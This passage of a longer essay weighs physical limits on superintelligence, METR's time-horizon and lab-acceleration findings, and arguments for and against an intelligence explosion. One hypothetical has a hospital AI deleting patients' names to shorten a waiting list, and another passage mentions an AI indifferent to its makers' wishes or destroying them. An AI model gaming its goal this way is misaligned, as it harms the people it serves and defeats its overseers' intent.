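No present machine comes near this limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit calculation. That is about 240 million times the minimum for one bit, although each calculation involves many bits. Wolpert (2021), in *The stochastic thermodynamics of computation*, adds that the physics available to Landauer could not properly describe real computers, which are often very small and always far from equilibrium. The limit is best read as the minimum energy needed for erasure, since a working computer will usually use more. It also applies only to erasure. Podcasts Distilled's *Physical limits and the long-term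 future (with Anders Sandberg)*, a summary of a podcast interview, describes reversible computing, in which the machine can undo every step, so it loses no information and in principle need not use any energy. Nobody has built a large computer that works this way.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a large mind can communicate. The last column below shows how long each delay would seem to a mind running a million times faster than a person's.

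| Width of the computer | Time for light to cross it | Delay as it would seem to the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| 15 centimetres (a brain) | 0.5 nanoseconds | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 3 metres | 10 nanoseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| 3,000 kilometres (nearly the Moon) | 10 milliseconds | about 3 hours |
| 140,000 kilometres (Jupiter) | about half a second | about 5 days |
| 300 million kilometres (Earth's orbit) | about 17 minutes | about 32 years |

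Many nerve fibres also need about 10 milliseconds to carry a signal across the brain. A computer nearly as wide as the Moon could therefore be as unified as a human mind if it thought at human speed, and a computer three metres wide could be as unified while thinking a million times faster. A Jupiter brain that thought this fast would behave more like a civilisation whose cities exchange letters. The Partially Examined Life (2015) explains that Bostrom recognises collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds together outperform any existing one, as well as minds that are faster or better than a human one. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the largest minds would tend to be collective.

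Heat, on the other hand, is a reason to spread a giant computer out. A solid ball the size of Jupiter that used as much power per litre as a brain would give off more than fifty times as much heat as the Sun, and its surface would have to be about 50,000 kelvins to radiate that heat away. StatNano (2024) reports that a planet-scale computer would probably have to be a swarm of separate nodes, since a solid one would get too hot and, according to Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, might collapse under its own weight. But a swarm that stretched around the Sun would have the delays in the last row of the table.

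Cooling the computer from 300 kelvins to 30 cuts the energy needed for each erasure to a tenth, but it also cuts the heat that each square metre of surface radiates to a ten-thousandth. The computer can therefore do ten times as much computation per joule but only a thousandth as much per second.

### What the limits mean for speed

These figures cap the final size and speed of a mind, but they don't by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion. On the podcast StarTalk, the science writer Adam Becker argued from physical limits against runaway technology. His argument works against endless growth, and it also casts some doubt on Kurzweil's forecast for 2045. At the brain's energy efficiency, a billion times all human intelligence would need about 750 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. To run on one percent of that sunlight, the machines would have to be about 75,000 times as efficient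 as brains, which is roughly Landauer's limit, assuming a thousand erasures per signal.

But the limits lie too far above the human brain to slow an AI that has just reached human level. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*'s example of a moderate takeoff, AIs are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. Neither Landauer's limit nor the speed of light rules this out, because an AI could become a thousand times as capable as a person and still be far from both limits.

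Engineering might impose a lower ceiling. SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) says there is no reason to think that human brains are the best possible, but points out that nothing in nature is orders of magnitude more intelligent, and that a brain's capacity may come with unavoidable trade-offs. This is a fair reason not to assume that someone can build whatever physics permits. It is weak evidence for a ceiling near the human level, though, because evolution was limited to brains that could fit through a birth canal and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb.

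Energy supply, waste heat and construction time bear more directly on the speed of a takeoff, and Sandberg discussed the first two in the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025). Their effect depends on the scale. Taking Jupiter apart and spreading it into a swarm would require about 170 years of the Sun's entire output, so even very clever designers could not build a computer of that mass soon. On Earth, Centauri Dreams reports that at current rates of growth, computing would need more power than the planet's total power input in roughly a century. A twenty-year takeoff would be over long before then.

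Over a few years, the electricity grid is the tighter constraint. Suppose an AI runs on 100 megawatts and needs ten times the power for each large step in ability. Three steps take it to 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use. Power stations and chip factories commonly take years to build, and even a superintelligent planner would have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. If progress depends on such increases in power, a takeoff could not happen within days.

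The same AI might instead find a way to do ten times as much useful work with the chips it already has. It would need no new power station, and the chips would give off no extra heat.

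## 2025 and 2026: life after a singularity, and AI that helps to build AI

In *After the Singularity*, an episode released on 28 August 2025, Arthur asks what life would be like after a singularity, an event he doubts will happen. His description begins with intelligence that "explodes beyond human comprehension", after which humanity may ascend, adapt or disappear.

He discusses the doubts before describing any future, in a five-minute chapter called "Is the Singularity Inevitable? The Case for Limits and Roadblocks". He then covers four scenarios in about five and a half minutes: an AI utopia, a "digital heaven", an AI wasteland and a hybrid civilization. Later he spends four minutes on why "even godlike minds might struggle", which brings his discussion of limits to about nine minutes.

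Chaos would limit how far ahead even a godlike mind could predict. Errors in a weather forecast double roughly every two days, so a machine that measured today's weather a thousand times more precisely could forecast about ten doublings, or three weeks, further ahead. In practice it would gain less, because the smallest disturbances grow much faster. Other obstacles are slow processes, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years no matter who designed the drug.

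Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee life after a singularity before it happens is a problem for any attempt to describe that life. None of the episode's chapter titles mentions the claim, and the format avoids it more than it answers it. The episode presents four scenarios rather than a forecast, and people can prepare for a wasteland without believing that one is coming. The physical limits are a better reply, but they only rule out some futures. Vinge could also point out that paradise, the afterlife, the ruined world and the union of man and machine are all old human ideas. If he is right, the real future is probably missing from the list, much as a chimpanzee imagining life with a human brain might think of more fruit but not of human institutions.

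Another chapter, "The Fermi Paradox and the Silent Singularity", connects the singularity to the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. Ships flying at one percent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of its age. Superintelligence makes the puzzle worse, because a machine that destroyed its makers would still be there, with as much reason as they had to gather energy and matter. The empty sky is therefore some evidence that singularities seldom end in an expanding machine empire, but it would look the same if there had never been any aliens to build one. It is not evidence about how fast a takeoff happens, because an empire that began with a forty-minute takeoff would by now look just like one that began with a forty-year takeoff.

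Arthur next discussed the dangers in *AI Alignment - Can We Make AI Safe?*, released on 16 October 2025. He singles out the danger of an AI that obeys without understanding. If a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list, for example, the AI might delete half the names. This is much closer to the paperclip maximizer than to Skynet, because the AI is following its instructions rather than rebelling. It doesn't require a sudden takeoff either, since a fairly stupid system can do it. But this is only part of the problem, because if the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could understand what the hospital wanted and still not care.

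Arthur appears to have released no episode on superintelligence in 2026. His 2025 episodes suggest that his view has changed little since 2016, and much less than the evidence has. He still puts the case for limits first, but he now gives more attention to what would follow if he were wrong.

### The shrinking doubling time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. That August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had fallen to about 135 days. METR's November 2026 update,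 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
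| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10 times |

At the old pace, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026.

A shrinking doubling time means that growth is faster than exponential. This should surprise anyone who expected improvements to become steadily harder to find. But task length in hours is an odd measure of intelligence. Someone who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a twelve-month one, so the later doublings may take less extra ability than the early ones. A machine that could do everything a skilled person can, at any length, would have an infinite time horizon but only human abilities. Its doubling time would have to shrink towards zero on the way there, even if its ability rose at a steady rate.

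The trend is fairly solid. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than ten percent in every version. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

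Messier work is harder for the models. The updated tests included some that call for judgment, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the benchmark trend with the companies' own data. He calculates that at 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its internal research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would delay the trend by only a year and a half, since five doublings at 3.6 months each multiply the horizon by 32. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations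 did.

### AI at work in the laboratories

An intelligence explosion depends on how good AI is at improving AI. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of this, the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried them out, so that the models' programming skill would not affect the results. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem, from a group of 24 experts they had recruited.

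Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, measured by the computing needed to reach the same scores (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

The same experiment also gives some support to the idea of diminishing returns. Measured by the final quality of the results, the models' progress did not accelerate and kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ this much because research on a given problem usually reaches a point where more experiments bring little improvement. After that, even a slightly better result would take much more computing, so a small gain in quality counts as a large gain in efficiency. The test also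 leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which may be the harder part of research.

The most detailed evidence of AI's effect on a whole company comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

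The estimate depends heavily on the method. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, METR found progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

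Anthropic's own public figure had been slightly lower, with the company reporting in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in the private version of that report Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically meaningless, but it matters for a company with safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

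The result surprised even people who expected rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also explains why outsiders could miss the change. Progress in public models alone can look like one jump on an otherwise unchanged trend, and the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

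OpenAI describes a similar change. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could greatly speed up the development of new models as early as 2027, and that he wants the companies to agree on a ceiling because the methods for understanding and monitoring AI may not keep up.

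The intern's results are mixed. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), measured how well its agents did different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours. They also did well at checking training runs, but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A human employee who failed more than half of all half-day tasks would not usually keep the job, but agents with that record might still be useful because they can work at any hour and be copied many times.

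Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the singularity "is here" in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). His evidence included the use of AI to propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Navier–Stokes problem, and an almost tenfold increase in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce. He argued that AI could reverse the long fall in research productivity on which Thorstad based much of his case.

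Clark quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, then told his audience to expect faster science, great wealth and possibly great danger. If those expectations are at all reliable, our models still work. He describes Kurzweil's acceleration with AI as the cause, and the evidence for that is now strong. The evidence is much weaker for an intelligence explosion, which would require the acceleration to keep causing further acceleration.

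### What still holds research up

Clark's own figure shows one reason for doubt. Anthropic's researchers produce nearly ten times as much code, yet the company's models improve only about twice as fast. Suppose that coding had been a fraction *f* of the work, that it became ten times faster and that nothing else changed. The whole process would then speed up by

1 / (1 − f + f/10)

For this to equal 2, f has to be about 0.56. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise the speedup only to 2.25, because the other 44 percent of the work would take as long as before. This estimate is crude, since much of the extra code may be of little value and AI also helps with other work. But it shows how a tenfold gain in one activity can produce only a twofold gain overall, and why further progress depends on AI taking over the rest of the work.

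Scientists in other fields may run into the same problem. If AI helps them think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, the untested ones will pile up. Science could still speed up, since scientists might be testing more ideas than before and choosing them from a better list. AI researchers have an advantage over biologists because they run their experiments on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow, though they still have to wait for chips.

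In 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made the fullest case against a rapid intelligence explosion, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which coding agents develop into research agents and AI progress goes from twice its normal speed to a hundred times within a few years. Lambert called this very unlikely. He argued that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could become superhuman because it only had to deal with the board and every game had a clear winner. He considered AI research messier, because people explore data, develop intuitions and gamble on large training runs based on them. His own team once found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved a model's mathematics, which he thought was a lucky find that a machine could not have reached by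 steadily improving a score.

He also doubted that rising benchmark scores reflected matching gains in general ability, because companies treat a new benchmark as a training goal and pay for data that closely resembles it. Each further gain needs more computing power, which is expensive, and the companies need much of it to serve their customers. Lambert did not believe they would hand billions of dollars' worth of chips to AI systems doing research in a data centre.

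Some of Lambert's predictions now look wrong. He expected no obvious acceleration, but METR has found one. He also doubted that training models on problems they could check would lead to discoveries, but in 2026 AI made several in mathematics. However, METR's AI-designed evaluations were useless, which fits his point about judgment, and a doubling of speed is far less than a hundredfold increase. In *AI 2027*, progress begins to accelerate steeply at twice the normal speed, so a doubling is consistent with both that scenario and Lambert's view.

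### A feedback loop or more money

A shrinking doubling time is what a feedback loop would produce, since better AI does more of the research and the next improvement arrives sooner. Rising investment would produce it as well. In its simplest form,

doubling time = effort needed for a doubling / effort spent per month

For the doubling time to fall from 7 months to 3.6, effort per month has to become 1.9 times as large relative to the effort a doubling requires. AI can supply the extra effort, but so can a company that hires twice as many researchers and buys twice as many chips, even if its AI contributes nothing, and the graph would look the same. The two causes could be told apart if spending stopped growing. If the loop of AI helping to build AI were strong enough, the doubling time would keep shrinking. If investment had caused the speedup, the doubling time would stop shrinking, and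 it would lengthen if each improvement were harder than the last. Nobody has tried this, because the companies keep spending more.

METR looked for the difference in Anthropic's accounts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. That counts against the simplest version of the investment explanation. But the two explanations are hard to separate completely, because AI labour also costs money, and investors pay for much of it. According to Udinmwen, some researchers at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would come to more than $8 million a year each if they did so every day.

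New methods can also speed up progress for a while. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check this way. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, predicted that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on compute and could no longer grow so much faster than the rest of that spending. The pace had not dropped back by November 2026.

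Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, divides the loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). A better model has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase the total research effort even if the supply of chips stays fixed, and that effort has to produce a better model. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage but only slightly strengthen the case for the second. A twofold speedup without faster growth in computing rules out the view that chips already hold everything back, but chips could still become the bottleneck later, when far more AI labour competes for them. Some methods may also work only at a larger scale, in which case better ideas could not make up for a lack of computing power. The case for the third stage looks slightly stronger, because progress came partly from reinforcement learning being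 easier to exploit than he had expected.

Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he once thought, but he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" even after that. He estimates that full automation would still make AI progress two to three times as fast without an explosion, and he doesn't think people could handle that pace either.
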